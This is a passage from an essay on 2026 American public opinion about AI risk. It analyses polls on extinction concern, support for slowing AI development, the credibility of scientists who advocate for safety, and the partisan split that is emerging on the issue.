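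By analogy, Hinton and Bengio could probably support safety rules without much harm to their reputations, though backing an unpopular policy might do more damage. But the fictional scientist in Kotcher's experiment had no obvious financial interest. Hubinger works for a company that was about to sell shares when he warned about its technology. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may judge an employee's advocacy by their opinion of the employer, which the experiment did not test.

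Backing a candidate seems riskier than backing a policy. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in October 2020. The following summer, Floyd Zhang told a randomly chosen part of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement, in a study he published in 2023. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less and scientists in general somewhat less, and their requests for the journal's articles on COVID vaccines fell by more than a third. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

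Scientific bodies that assess AI could expect a similar loss if they endorsed a candidate. The experiment is less informative about campaign money from Anthropic and its rivals, because people don't expect a company to be as impartial as a scientific journal. People's views of Biden and Trump were also already fixed and split by party, while their views of AI largely were not.

### Believing, ranking and paying

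Polls taken after Coxon's resignation found widespread concern about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, released on September 30, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Because the question includes both "could" and "potentially", someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can still say yes. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents in another September poll saw a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll on the same subject, though people can see a risk without being terrified by it.

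The survey question with the longest record is ambiguous. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Respondents could have taken this to mean how likely the event is or how bad it would be. In early 2026 YouGov asked the same question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned. Any technology includes AI, so the figure should have been at least as high as the 46% for AI alone, unless concern about AI had fallen since 2023. Naming a specific danger probably makes it easier to imagine.

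People can be concerned about extinction from AI and still worry more about other things. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. In another 2023 poll by YouGov, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. No comparable ranking seems to have appeared since Coxon's post, so it is unclear whether the post led people to rank AI higher. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing a 2026 voter poll with The Argument, worried that only a crisis would make the issue matter more to the public.

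Polls also suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents favored making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. It also found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose careful development.

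These majorities are large, but each question puts the burden on companies or the country. None of the pollsters asked people to accept a higher bill or a longer wait for a medicine that AI might help discover. When pollsters asked Americans in 2021 about a monthly fee on their energy bills to combat climate change, 52% supported paying $1, and support fell as the fee rose, even though most thought climate change was a serious problem. Support for slowing AI could also shrink once voters see what they would have to give up.

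### Is fear of AI becoming partisan?

As late as October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes psychology research, found that Americans' political views had no significant effect on their overall concern about AI. YouGov (2026) found in early June that majorities of both parties still said AI was advancing too quickly.

By September, Democrats and Republicans were further apart. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research organization, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, with a 22-point gap between the parties (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers by ideology instead of party.

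| Poll | Respondents who said | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |
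| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

It is unclear whether the September debate split the parties over the speed of AI. The gap was only 5 points in June, but the two polls used different samples and answer choices, so some of the change may not be real. It is also unclear whether the debate persuaded more people overall that AI is moving too fast, because Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already put that share at 63% in February. The comparison by ideology is more reliable because the same firm asked about the same fear both times. Liberals' concern rose by 19 points in three years, while conservatives' barely changed.

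Opinion on climate change began to divide in much the same way. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright reported that in 1997 about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, 76% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans said so, and most of the gap came from Democrats becoming more convinced. An issue can therefore become partisan without a backlash if only one side heeds new warnings.

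Some of the rise among liberals may be a reaction to President Trump, who has opposed slowing AI for fear that China will gain an advantage. Only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of how he was handling AI. The link to Trump is a guess, because the polls did not ask people why they had changed their minds.

Republicans and Democrats still disagree less about what the government should do. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, with similar shares in both parties. But respondents could call every goal important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the parties differed over China and economic growth, which mattered more to Republicans, and the environment, which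 mattered more to Democrats.

Neither party is widely trusted to handle AI. In the same poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would do better.

All of these polls predate the November elections, so they can't show whether the Democrats' victory widened the gap. In early December, politicians were still not neatly divided along party lines. Cruz had voiced alarm, and the Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act each had a Republican backer. But voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from their party's leaders. If Democrats use their new majorities to pass a strong bill and Trump vetoes it, many Republicans who now say they are worried about AI will have a reason to reconsider.
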